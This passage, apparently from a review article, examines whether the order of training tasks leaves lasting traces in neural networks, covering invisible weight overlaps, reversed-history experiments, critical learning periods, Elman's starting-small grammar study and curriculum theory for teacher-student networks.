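The first term is the two-weight example again, with ‖m‖² + ‖z‖² setting the speed. The other terms appear because the overlaps share lists, so a change to m that corrects σ_zm also moves σ_vm. A matrix G collects the factors for all four overlaps. Apart from a common factor of 1/N, it is

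| Overlap that changes | g_zm | g_zu | g_vm | g_vu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_zm | ‖m‖² + ‖z‖² | σ_mu | σ_zv | 0 |
| σ_zu | σ_mu | ‖u‖² + ‖z‖² | 0 | σ_zv |
| σ_vm | σ_zv | 0 | ‖m‖² + ‖v‖² | σ_mu |
| σ_vu | 0 | σ_zv | σ_mu | ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² |

All the entries come from σ_mu, σ_zv and the four squared lengths. These six numbers, called the loss-invisible overlaps, do not appear in the equation for the output, so they do not affect the present error, but they determine how fast and in what direction the network learns. They change in a way that depends only on the four visible overlaps and the slopes, so the ten numbers fully describe learning. In simulations with 500 units, the ten equations predicted the full network's error throughout training.

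### Learning as a probe of hidden differences

Two networks can therefore behave identically until they learn something new. Ger and Barak built a pair with the same visible overlaps but different values of σ_mu and ‖u‖². The two networks' outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When Ger and Barak then trained both on the fading-memory task, the error plateaued for a while in only one.

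A difference in the invisible overlaps can also affect the solution that the network ends up with. On the same task, starting with u much longer than v changed how the network split the required product between σ_zu and σ_vm.

Ger and Barak suggest using learning as a probe in biological experiments too. If two animals perform a task equally well but learn the next one differently, their circuits may differ in ways that recordings during the first task would miss. Learning would not reveal every difference, though. In the two-weight network, for example, the output follows the same course from z = 2 and m = 0.5 as from z = 0.5 and m = 2. Motivation and attention also affect how fast an animal learns, so a difference in speed would be weak evidence about the animals' synapses.

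### Training on A, then B, then A again

To test whether the invisible overlaps store a record of past tasks, Ger and Barak trained a linear network on a memory that fades at a rate of 0.2 (task A), then on one that fades at 0.4 (task B), then on A again. After the second stage on A, all ten overlaps had returned to the values they had after the first.

The explanation resembles that of the two-weight network. In the linear case, the error depends only on products that pair z or v with m or u. Gradient flow then keeps a whole matrix constant:

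K = zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is z_i z_j + v_i v_j − m_i m_j − u_i u_j. This extends the imbalance z² − m² from single weights to lists of weights.

K does not quite guarantee an exact return, because it places only four independent constraints on the ten overlaps, and fixing the four visible overlaps still leaves two degrees of freedom. Ger and Barak point to an additional constraint from the task, in which σ_zu and σ_vm affect the error only through their product. On other tasks, a linear network might keep a slight trace of earlier training.

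When they then added random noise to the target outputs, K began to drift, and the invisible overlaps drifted with it. In particular, ‖u‖² fell steadily while performance on A hardly changed. K also changed when they trained with Adam, and the invisible overlaps settled at new values after the detour through B.

The drift under noise happened while the network was training on A. An otherwise identical network that had never trained on B would probably have drifted in the same direction, so the drift is not a memory of task B. The experiment did not include such a network, so it shows only that the invisible overlaps can change while the function stays the same.

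### Why nonlinear units change the result

Ger and Barak next replaced the linear units with units that level off under strong input, using a function similar to tanh. In a large network whose weights follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this multiplies the feedback and the output by an average gain of

1/√(1 + πΔ/2)

where Δ is the average squared activity of the units:

Δ = κ_m²‖m‖² + κ_u²‖u‖² + 2κ_m κ_u σ_mu

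The gain is 1 when activity is very weak and falls to 0.62 when Δ is 1. The output now depends on ‖m‖², ‖u‖² and σ_mu because they affect how close the units are to their limits.

Between pulses, the flip-flop network holds its memory at a level where the feedback exactly offsets the decay, so σ_vu times the gain must equal 1. If σ_vu is 2, the gain must be 0.5, which happens when Δ is about 1.9. The two memory states then lie at κ_u = ±1.4 if ‖u‖² = 1 and at ±0.7 if ‖u‖² = 4, so the larger ‖u‖² halves the output. In a linear network, changing ‖u‖² alone would not affect the output.

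So seven overlaps are visible in the nonlinear network and only three remain invisible: ‖v‖², ‖z‖² and σ_zv. Gradient flow no longer keeps K constant, because the error now also depends on products of m and u with each other and with themselves. Other nonlinearities may preserve more. The theorem by Kunin and colleagues gives one constant for each hidden unit in feedforward networks of rectified linear units, whose output is zero for negative input and proportional to positive input.

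The seven visible overlaps fix the parts of z and v that lie in the plane of m and u. The three invisible numbers describe the parts outside this plane, which do not affect the output or the feedback. Training on different first tasks rotates the plane differently and leaves different unused parts behind. Once the network has learned the last task, the error has no gradient that would remove them.

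### Twins with different first tasks

Ger and Barak tested this with ten pairs of twins. Each twin trained for 30,000 epochs on its first task, either the flip-flop or adding up a stimulus. Both twins in a pair then trained for another 30,000 epochs to imitate the same teacher network. In the example they plot, the twins' visible overlaps ended at nearly the same values, but their invisible overlaps did not.

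Ger and Barak trained a classifier to predict the first task from the overlaps of 16 networks and tested it on the other four, using 50 random splits. Initially, both the visible and the invisible overlaps were informative. The visible ones were informative only because training had stopped just short of convergence, leaving a small difference that the classifier could detect. When they added a little random noise to the overlaps, predictions from the visible ones fell to chance, but the invisible ones still predicted the first task.

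This is much better evidence of path dependence than the drift under noisy targets, because the twins differ only in their first task. But the sample is small, and all 50 splits reuse the same 20 networks. The last stage also had no weight decay, which would have shrunk the unused parts of z and v, so a trace that lasts 30,000 epochs here might disappear much sooner under ordinary training settings.

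A further limitation is that Ger and Barak ran the twin experiment on the ten equations rather than on full networks, to save computing time and to make sure that the Gaussian assumption held.

That assumption can fail. In full networks of 1,000 units learning the flip-flop, the weights stayed close to Gaussian at a learning rate of 0.05. At a rate of 0.5, or with Adam, they did not, and the equations no longer reproduced the network's output. The theory therefore does not cover nonlinear networks trained with Adam, although many researchers train their networks this way.

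The restriction to rank one is less serious for linear networks. Ger and Barak worked out the rank-two case, which has 9 visible and 12 invisible overlaps, and their predictions matched the simulations. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the rank but does not depend on the number of units. A more serious limitation is that they train the lists u and v directly, whereas most other studies train the whole connection matrix, which usually also contains random connections that this theory leaves out.

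### When a trace changes the function

The last task completely determined the function that the twin networks computed. If the last stage has too few examples to determine the function, a trace of earlier training in the weights can change the network's answers to new inputs.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed this situation in diagonal linear networks. These are feedforward networks in which each input reaches the output through its own multiplied weights, whose combined effect is a coefficient β. After pretraining on one task, Anguita and colleagues reset the output weights to a fixed size and trained on a second task by gradient flow. Among all the coefficients that fit the new data, training selects those with the lowest total cost, and the cost formula depends on the starting weights. In one limit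 the cost is the sum of

β² / |β_pre|

over the inputs, where β_pre is the coefficient after pretraining. Inputs that mattered in the first task are then cheap to use in the second.

Suppose two inputs always have the same value in the new data, and the correct output equals that value. Any coefficients that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If the coefficients after pretraining were 4 and 1, the new ones will be 0.8 and 0.2. If training instead picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as it does when the starting weights are very large, they will be 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the network learned before. The two networks give the same answers on the new training data, but when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, one outputs 0.8 and the other 0.5.

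The first task has this effect because the output weights are reset before the next stage. Gradient flow keeps the imbalances constant during each stage, but the reset changes them by amounts that depend on what the network has learned. Anguita and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights also affected how well pretrained image classifiers generalized after further training on two new classes.

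Traces of earlier training can help a network learn a new task. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that a network needs fewer examples of the new task if pretraining has already singled out the relevant inputs with the right signs. But traces can also be harmful. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that a temporary fault in the input early in training has permanent effects. These effects depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

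### Weights, activity and representation

In the nonlinear theory, the trace lies in parts of z and v that do not affect the activity. Twins with the same m, u and visible overlaps would respond identically to every input, unit by unit, so their CKA would be 1. The theory therefore does not by itself explain why networks with different histories would have different task representations, such as the differences Mutlu found in the activity of image classifiers, which persisted through a long common stage of training.

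In the linear network the separation is less strict. The invisible overlaps do not affect κ_m and κ_u, but the units' activity is κ_m m + κ_u u, and its average square, Δ, contains ‖m‖², ‖u‖² and σ_mu. An experimenter who recorded from all the units could therefore detect a change in these overlaps. For example, when the two-weight network moves from z = 2 and m = 0.5 to z = m = 1, the activity of its hidden unit doubles while the output stays the same. CKA ignores such a uniform change of scale, but in a larger network some directions of activity may grow more than others, and then CKA changes too.

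In a two-layer linear network, any invertible transformation of the hidden activity leaves the output unchanged if the next layer reverses it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) used this freedom in *Not all solutions are created equal* to arrange the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without losing accuracy.

Braun and colleagues proved that this freedom disappears among solutions with the smallest possible weights, where the training data completely determine how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. The pattern of similarities is also fixed in solutions that are as robust as possible to noise in the weights, but robustness to noise in the input is not enough to fix it. Their analysis doesn't cover the path that training takes among the available solutions, but it suggests that prolonged weight decay in linear networks would remove differences in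 representation along with the hidden differences in the weights.

Weight decay cannot erase the difference between solutions that lie on separate branches. In the two-weight network, −2 and −0.5 also solve p = 1, and weight decay takes them to −1 and −1, never to 1 and 1. Turner and colleagues found isolated groups of solutions in small nonlinear recurrent networks. An earlier task might leave a network close to one such group, for example one that keeps time on a limit cycle. Its activity could then still differ from that of networks in other groups, even after a last stage of training that erases every difference within the group.

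## Experiments that reverse the training order and then train identically

Theory shows that a network's activity could keep a trace of earlier training, but whether it does must be tested experimentally. Mutlu's comparison of A→B→C with B→A→C isolates the effect of history most cleanly, because both networks start from the same weights and finish with identical training on C.

### Reversed histories on handwritten digits

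In Mutlu's main experiment, task A contains images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and task B the digits 5 to 9. Each lasts for ten passes through the images. C contains 5,000 images of every digit. The networks are small: two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, feed a layer of 128 units and then ten outputs. Mutlu compares the two networks of a pair by their CKA in the second convolutional layer and in the 128-unit layer, and combines the two values into a history score:

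H = 1 − (CKA_conv + CKA_128)/2

A score of 0 means that the activity has the same geometry in both networks. Of 20 pairs, 16 met the criterion for matching accuracy within 10,000 updates on C, and their scores at that point ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. The table gives the averages for this and the other experiments. Its last column is the share of test images that the two networks answered differently.

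| Experiment | Pairs | Updates on C | History score | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, when accuracy first matched | 16 | up to 10,000 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| Main, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Longer common training | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Rotated digits, when accuracy first matched | 5 | up to 10,000 | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| Ordinary units, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
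| Leaky units, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

After 50,000 common updates, the two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. They disagreed on 2.9 per cent of images, and their error rates added up to about 3.2 per cent, so they seem to have shared few mistakes.

Despite the difference in geometry, linear readouts can identify the digits about equally well from either network, given enough labelled images. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 updates and trained new linear readouts on the 128-unit layer. With 25 labelled images per digit, the readouts from networks that had learned A first were about one percentage point more accurate. With 500 per digit, the difference was 0.09 points, well within the half-point margin that Mutlu had set in advance for equivalence.

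In the main experiment, one network has just practised the low digits when it enters the common stage and the other has just practised the high digits, so they have different classes to relearn. The rotated-digit experiment removes this difference. Tasks A and B both contain all ten digits, upright in A and rotated by 90 degrees in B, and C mixes the two orientations. The history score was no lower than in the main experiment.

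Early training may have a lasting effect because it permanently silences some units, and the leaky units test this possibility. Ordinary units output zero for negative input, where their slope is also zero. If early training makes a unit silent for every image, gradient descent cannot change the weights that lead into it, and the unit stays silent. A leaky unit keeps a small slope for negative input, so training can still change those weights. The history score was almost the same with both kinds of unit after 10,000 updates, but after 50,000 it was lower with leaky units in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish the effect (p = 0.097 in a paired t-test), and most of the score remained with leaky units, so silent units explain at most part of it.

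### How much of the score is due to history

Mutlu reports no pairs of training runs with the same history but different data order or different seeds. Without them, readers can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from task order and how much would appear between any two runs.

The second share could be large. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights and trained both on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, with a region of higher error on the straight line between their weights. The same change had much less effect later. Mutlu's twins receive different images from the first batch, when networks are most sensitive, so they would probably diverge even if the content of the tasks made no difference.

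To subtract the part that is not due to task order, let AB and BA be the two networks of a pair, and let AB′ and BA′ be copies with the same histories but reshuffled examples within A and B. With the same starting weights and the same C for all four, the estimate is

history effect = H(AB, BA) − ½ [H(AB, AB′) + H(BA, BA′)]

If reshuffled pairs scored 0.12, for example, task order would account for only about 0.02 of Mutlu's 0.139. The reshuffling has to start with the first task, because control pairs that separated only just before C would have less chance to diverge, which would make the effect of history look too large.

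The average score rose between 10,000 and 50,000 updates, but the statistical evidence for the rise is weak. If the rise is real, the networks were still becoming more different from each other under identical training. Amplification of small differences would explain this at least as well as a stored record of the first task.

The long common stage may also be a weaker test than its 128 passes through C suggest, because once a network fits nearly all its training images, the gradients become small and further updates change little. Mutlu also left out weight decay, which is one of the main forces that erase old differences in the linear theory. The networks are small and feedforward, all the images come from one collection of digits, and the study has a single author, so others need to replicate it.

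### Experiments with a same-history baseline

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, separate the effects of training history from random variation between runs. They started with four image networks pretrained on a large image collection. In one experiment, they trained each network to tell deer from frogs, then copied it. One copy learned trucks and ships, and the other learned horses and airplanes. Both then learned birds and cars from identical batches, followed by cats and dogs.

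Instead of comparing the final activity, Deng and colleagues tracked how the activity for a fixed set of deer and frog images moved during each stage. If D is the matrix of these movements, with one row per image, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of unit length, the share of the movement that lies along those directions is

‖DU‖² / ‖D‖²

The researchers identified the main directions of movement during the second task from six runs with each history, then tested them on six other pairs of runs. In every model, later movement followed the directions typical of the network's own history more than those of the other history. In one branch of ResNet-18, a standard network, 27 per cent of the movement followed the directions of its own history and 23 per cent followed those of the other. In the other branch, the shares were 26 and 21 per cent. Quirks of a single run cannot explain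 these differences, because the directions came from different runs.

The preference usually weakened during the second common task. In the model where it had been strongest on these images, it fell from 7 to 0.7 percentage points in one branch and from 9 to 2.6 in the other. Each stage lasted only five passes through the data, so a longer common stage might remove the preference. The copies also learned different material rather than the same material in reverse order. Finally, the result concerns the directions in which representations change, not the networks' final solutions.

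In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a single network retains a trace of its training order. They trained a small language model on facts about invented names, in six stages with different names in each. A linear classifier could then tell from the model's activity whether a name came from the first stage or the last, with more than 90 per cent accuracy on names the classifier had not seen. After they trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was about 63 per cent, having stayed mostly flat after the first few passes. For models trained on the mixture from the start, it was 50 per cent, which is chance. This is good evidence that a trace of order can survive later training on mixed data, but the trace concerns when the model learned particular facts, not how it performs a task.

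### The order in which features are learned

A low CKA after different histories does not have to mean that the networks compute in different ways. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained feedforward networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks reported both perfectly on new lists. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

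R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − r‖²) / (average of ‖r‖²)

Here r is the layer's activity for one input list minus the mean, f is the value of the feature, and Wf is the best linear prediction of r from f. The easy feature explained far more of the activity than the hard feature did.

Networks learn the easy feature first, so Lampinen and colleagues separated difficulty from order by training some networks on the hard feature alone until they mastered it, then adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how strongly the networks represented the two features, but did not close it. A network can also represent the hard feature indirectly, through combinations of the feature's four inputs. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all activity related to those inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that learned the hard feature first, but remained large in those that learned both together. Order therefore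 affects how strongly a network represents a feature, even when accuracy is the same. The results are averages over ten seeds, so a chance difference between two runs is unlikely to explain them.

Such a change in strength is enough to produce a history score like Mutlu's. Suppose two networks represent the same two independent features, each along its own direction, and nothing else. In one network the features account for 80 and 20 per cent of the activity, and in the other for 50 per cent each. Their CKA is

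(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / √[(0.8² + 0.2²)(0.5² + 0.5²)] ≈ 0.86

which gives a history score of 0.14, although both networks hold exactly the same information in the same form. Mutlu's networks may differ in this way, in a deeper way, or both.

The bias towards features learned early has exceptions. Networks trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which switches off random units during training, could represent the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Some image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster.

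### Early deficits that outlast normal training

Studies of critical learning periods also give networks the same final training, but one network starts with damaged data. The analogy is to children born with cataracts, whose sight may remain poor if surgery comes too late. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that image classifiers trained first on blurred images remained less accurate even after long training on sharp ones. Blur did most harm during the early phase of rapid learning, around 30 passes through the data, and little or none later. Changes to the high-level structure of the images had no such critical period. The critical period was shorter without weight decay and longer with stronger weight decay. Weight decay can therefore prolong a network's sensitivity to damaged data, whereas the two-weight example might suggest that it only reduces the effects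 of earlier training.

The lasting harm depends heavily on the learning rate in the last stage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with coarsely pixelated images followed by 160 passes through clean ones. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent with each pass. After 140 passes through pixelated images it would be about 0.0014, so the network would start on the clean images with a learning rate about 70 times smaller than a new network's. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 for the clean stage, the gap in accuracy nearly closed. When the first stage used a small set of clean images instead of pixelated ones, the gap disappeared.

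The 2017 paper also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate is not the whole cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* attributes such periods partly to competition between pathways, such as those from the two eyes, and reports that a deficit does more damage in deeper networks. Early training on different data can also help later learning. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which language models, unlike people, learned a second language better after training on a first.

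Such effects can exist even when networks perform equally well. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled children who forget their birth language after adoption abroad. They trained speech-recognition networks on German, switched them to French, and compared them with networks trained only on French. With equal total training, the two groups predicted French text from speech with 93.6 and 93.7 per cent accuracy. The learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, so a falling rate could not have preserved the German.

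They tabulated the similarities between recordings in each network, then compared networks by correlating these tables, using networks with different seeds as a baseline. In the first four layers, the switched networks stayed slightly closer to German-only networks than French-only networks were. The shift was about 8 per cent of the distance from that baseline to the similarity between two networks that had learned the same language. But networks that had switched from English to French shifted by 6 per cent, so the measure could not separate an effect of German from an effect of switching languages.

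Relearning revealed a difference between the networks that did not show in their accuracy on the last task. The networks that had started with German needed 14 per cent fewer steps to reach a fixed accuracy in German than the French-only networks, and 13 per cent fewer than those that had started with English. This advantage shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues exchanged the earliest layers with those of a French-only network. The experiment is a practical example of using learning as a probe, as Ger and Barak propose.

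### What recurrent networks would need

No published experiment seems to combine reversed orders, an identical last stage, a same-history baseline and a comparison of the resulting dynamics in ordinary recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. Ger and Barak's twins come close, but they are simulations of ten equations, and the comparison is between their weights. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, recurrent networks trained first on different sub-tasks reach different solutions to the same full task, but the experiment varies the content of early training, not its order. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* varies the order but reports only performance.

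The choice of the last task matters because recurrent networks forget quickly. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes a recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks one after another. Without further practice, its accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. If C is a new task, both networks may therefore have lost A and B by the end, and the experiment tests whether the order of A and B still affects how they solve C. If C mixes A and B, as in Mutlu's experiments, the networks have to relearn what they have lost, and the experiment tests whether they rebuild it in the same way.

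When the 18-task network kept practising old trials, it retained nearly all the tasks, but its activity continued to change. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much a single network's activity changes over the same number of updates while its performance stays constant.

Because CKA can miss differences in dynamics, the comparison should also include the networks' fixed points, limit cycles, and responses to longer delays and unfamiliar inputs.

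A suitable experiment could train networks on a flip-flop task (A) and a rhythm production task (B) in either order, then on interval reproduction (C). The flip-flop favours fixed points and the rhythm requires a limit cycle, while networks can solve interval reproduction with or without one. For each set of starting weights, the experimenter would train four networks, two in each order, and would shuffle the examples differently for the two networks that share an order. If order matters, the proportion of networks that time intervals with a limit cycle should differ between the two orders by more than reshuffling alone would produce. Repeating the training on C with different lengths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay would then show how much of it is needed to remove the difference.

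## When an easy-to-hard order changes the result and when only the speed

Most curricula move from easy to hard versions of one task, rather than reversing the order of two tasks, and are compared with networks trained on the hard version from the start. If those networks do worse, they may be stuck, or they may only need more training. An early dispute was about whether a recurrent network can learn a grammar from complex sentences without first seeing simple ones.

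### Learning a grammar from simple sentences first

Elman (1993, *Learning and development in neural networks*) trained a recurrent network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The artificial language had singular and plural nouns, verbs with and without objects, and relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" instead of "sees", the network must retain information about the plural subject "boys" from four words earlier.

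Elman's network failed even on its training sentences when it was trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes chose the right main verb after several clauses, yet made agreement errors between neighbouring words. Elman then divided training into five phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase contained only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the fifth. With this phased training, the network learned the language and handled new sentences well.

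Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried limiting the network's memory instead of its input. In the first phase he erased the network's feedback after every third or fourth word, and in later phases he gradually lengthened this interval. The first phase took 12 passes through the training data, compared with five when the input was limited, but the final performance was just as good.

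In Elman's explanation, both methods initially confine learning to short, simple stretches of language. The network learns from these to distinguish nouns from verbs, singular from plural, and verbs that need an object from verbs that do not. These early distinctions narrow the search for a way to handle complex sentences. The successful network encoded such distinctions along separate directions of activity, while the failed network's activity was noisier and less organised. Elman therefore claims an effect on final performance and task representation as well as speed.

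*Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (Rohde and Plaut, 1997) found that recurrent networks could learn languages with complex sentences without starting small, and that delaying those sentences often made learning worse. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) reached the same conclusion in a longer series of simulations.

One difference was in the languages. Elman's grammar had rules for number and objects but none for meaning, whereas Rohde and Plaut also restricted which nouns could go with which verbs. Such restrictions can help a network remember the subject of a sentence. Suppose that in some language people walk only dogs and only dogs bark. In "the dog that the boys walk barks", "walk" indicates that the subject is a dog just before the network has to predict "barks". Simple sentences have only one clause, so they contain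 no such clues across clauses. Starting small hindered learning more as Rohde and Plaut made their languages more like English in this way.

The random starting weights may also explain Elman's failure. If they are very small, hardly any error signal reaches the earlier words, and the network can go a long time without improving. In that case, the training order would have changed only how fast the network learned. But Elman reports that both the failure and the success recurred with other ranges of starting weights, other learning rates and other architectures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

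The later simulations refute the strong claim that recurrent networks must start small to learn grammars of this type. But order can still matter, and Elman gives an example in which starting small does lasting harm. In the exclusive-or task (XOR), the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If training starts without the case where both inputs are 1, the other three cases also fit a simpler rule, "answer 1 if either input is 1". According to Elman, a network that has learned this rule typically cannot adjust when the fourth case is added.

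A network still needs the distinction between nouns and verbs that it learned from simple sentences when the sentences become complex, but to solve XOR it has to give up the simpler rule it learned from the easy cases.

### Shaping a network with gated memory

In *Flexible shaping*, Krueger and Dayan (2009) gave a network a task with nested rules. The network receives a stream of digits and letters. If the latest digit was a 1, it must respond to an X that follows an A, and if it was a 2, to a Y that follows a B. The network therefore has to remember both the latest digit, while more letters arrive, and the previous letter. It had memory cells with trainable gates that controlled when to store information and when to discard it.

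Krueger and Dayan taught the components of the task in small steps. This shaping made learning much faster, and the speedup grew with how long the network had to remember information. The shaped networks also performed better than unshaped ones when the experimenters changed the task, for example by reversing a rule. This second result suggests that shaping led to a different internal solution, because the changed task revealed a difference between the networks that performance on the original task did not.

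The effect of training order may depend on the network's design. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) note in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* that early demonstrations such as Elman's and Krueger and Dayan's required substantial changes to the architecture or the learning rule. They studied the effect of order alone in a much simpler network.

### Why order may affect only speed

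Saglietti and colleagues used a teacher-student model, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Both have a single layer of weights. The teacher outputs +1 or −1 according to a weighted sum of its inputs, in which half of the inputs have zero weight. The student has to learn which inputs matter and how much.

The irrelevant inputs make an example easy or hard. In easy examples they are all zero, and in hard ones they vary as much as the relevant inputs. If Δ is their variance, the student's accuracy is

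accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arcsin[c / √(1 + Δq)]

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the student's and the teacher's relevant weights, and is 1 if they point in the same direction. q is the ratio of the student's squared weights on irrelevant inputs to those on relevant ones. A student with c = 1 and q = 1 answers every easy example correctly, because Δ is 0 for those examples, but only 75 per cent of the hard ones. If q falls to 0.1, its accuracy on hard examples rises to 90 per cent.

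Saglietti and colleagues first let the student see each example once. With the best learning rate, weight decay and starting weights for each order, the easy-to-hard student learned faster than one trained in random order. Its final accuracy on hard examples was also always higher, though the gain was modest. In some conditions even a hard-to-easy order beat random order, perhaps because the student could make better use of the clean examples when they came last.

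This ranking depends on the settings. When the starting weights were large, the hard-to-easy order performed best. One likely reason is that an input of zero produces no correction to its weight, so only weight decay can shrink the large random weights on irrelevant inputs during the easy stage.

Saglietti and colleagues next trained the student repeatedly on each stage's examples until it stopped improving. The easy stage then had no effect on the result. With weight decay, the error of this single-layer network is convex, with one lowest point. The last set of examples determines where that point is, and training reaches it from any starting weights. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the endpoint of gradient flow depends on the starting weights.

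Order can affect even this student if the learning rule ties the stages together. Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the current weights and those at the end of the previous stage. For a single weight w, suppose the first stage ends at 3 and the second stage alone would lead to 1. With the penalty, the second stage minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½g(w − 3)²

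and ends at w = (1 + 3g)/(1 + g). If g is 0, the result is 1 and the first stage leaves no trace. If g is 0.25, the result is 1.4, however long training continues.

The weights on irrelevant inputs shrink to zero during the easy stage, and the penalty can help by keeping them small when training moves to the hard examples. With the best penalty strength, the easy-to-hard order almost always gave the highest accuracy, followed by hard-to-easy and then by training on all the examples together. The gain was largest when few inputs mattered. When more than half mattered, splitting the examples into two stages could lower accuracy by more than the order raised it.

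The same method also helped a single-layer network classify photographs shown beside a distracting second image, whose contrast increased from one stage to the next. But this kind of penalty makes the last stage different for networks with different training histories, so the result depends on training order by design. Saglietti and colleagues took the idea from theories of how synapses stabilise after learning. If animals' synapses do this, a curriculum could have lasting effects in animals that it would not have in an ordinary network.

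### Component skills and rare rewards

In shaping, a trainer teaches parts of a task before the whole, which ordering examples by noise does not capture. Lee and colleagues model shaping with a student that learns from rewards. In each episode, the student makes T choices between two options and changes its weights only if all T are correct.

At first the student guesses, so its probability of earning a reward in an episode with T choices is (½)^T. This is 1 in 8 for three choices, 1 in 256 for eight, and less than 1 in a million for twenty. With eight choices, there is a 37 per cent chance that the student gets no reward in its first 256 episodes. Progress then speeds up sharply. At 60 per cent accuracy per choice, 1 in 60 eight-choice episodes earns a reward, and at 90 per cent almost half do. The student therefore spends most of its training time getting slightly above chance. Lee and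 colleagues find that the time to learn one skill is roughly proportional to 2^(T−2)/(T−2), so learning twelve choices takes almost ten times as long as learning eight.

The full task combines several such skills. Each skill produces a signal for every choice, and the right answer depends on a weighted sum of these signals. The student has to learn both the skills and their weights.

In this model, practising one skill alone makes every reward more informative, but it doesn't make early rewards more frequent, since each episode still contains T choices. In the full task, how much a reward improves a skill depends on how much weight the student already gives that skill and how much the skill matters for the answer. The time to learn a skill grows as 1/a², where a is the product of the student's starting weight for the skill and the correct weight.

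For two skills, the training times are approximately proportional to

skills first: 2 · 2^(T−2) + P^(2−T)

full task at once: 2^(T−2) / (a₁² + a₂²)

where P is the probability of a correct choice when the student has mastered both skills but not yet their weights. The table works this out for eight choices, when a is the same for both skills. The match is the cosine between the student's starting weights and the correct ones.

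| Match between starting and correct weights | Skills first | Full task at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 129 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 512 |
| 0.25 | 154 | 2,048 |

The formulas leave out constants, so only the trend is meaningful. Shaping saves almost nothing if the student already gives each skill the right weight, and a great deal if its initial weights are far off. Most of the time in the shaped condition is spent learning the skills. Combining them is relatively quick, because a student with good skills already performs above chance even when its weights are poor. In simulations, the advantage of shaping grew with the number of choices and with the mismatch between the initial weights and the right ones.

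Without noise, shaping and direct training lead to the same performance, so shaping affects only the speed of learning. When learning is noisy, shaping can also change the result, as in the simulations where only the shaped networks learned the combined task. This happened mainly when the noise affected the weights given to the skills. A shaped network has to deal with that noise only after it has mastered the skills, while a directly trained network has to learn the skills with that noise present.

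The model cannot show whether shaping leads to a different internal solution, because the student has a separate module for each skill. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network without such modules might find other solutions when it learns the full task directly, and that those solutions might transfer less well to new combinations of the skills.

### Choosing the next step from successes and failures

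A trainer also has to decide when to make the task harder. In simulations by Tong and colleagues, a step-by-step teacher failed when the steps were too large. Suppose a student performs each of five actions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and so completes all five in 77 per cent of attempts. If it has only a 15 per cent chance of getting a sixth action right, it will complete the longer sequence in 12 per cent of attempts. These failures weaken the actions it had already learned, starting with the last and working back to the first.

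To find a better strategy, Tong and colleagues used a planning algorithm whose only input is the student's past successes and failures. It estimates how well the student has learned each action, simulates possible futures and chooses the next difficulty level. The algorithm often went back to an easier level before trying a harder one again.

This planning takes a lot of computing, so the researchers derived a simpler rule from it. The teacher raises the difficulty when the success rate is high, keeps it constant when the rate is low but rising, and lowers it when the rate begins to fall. A conventional "staircase" procedure lowers the difficulty whenever success drops below a fixed level, even if the student is improving.

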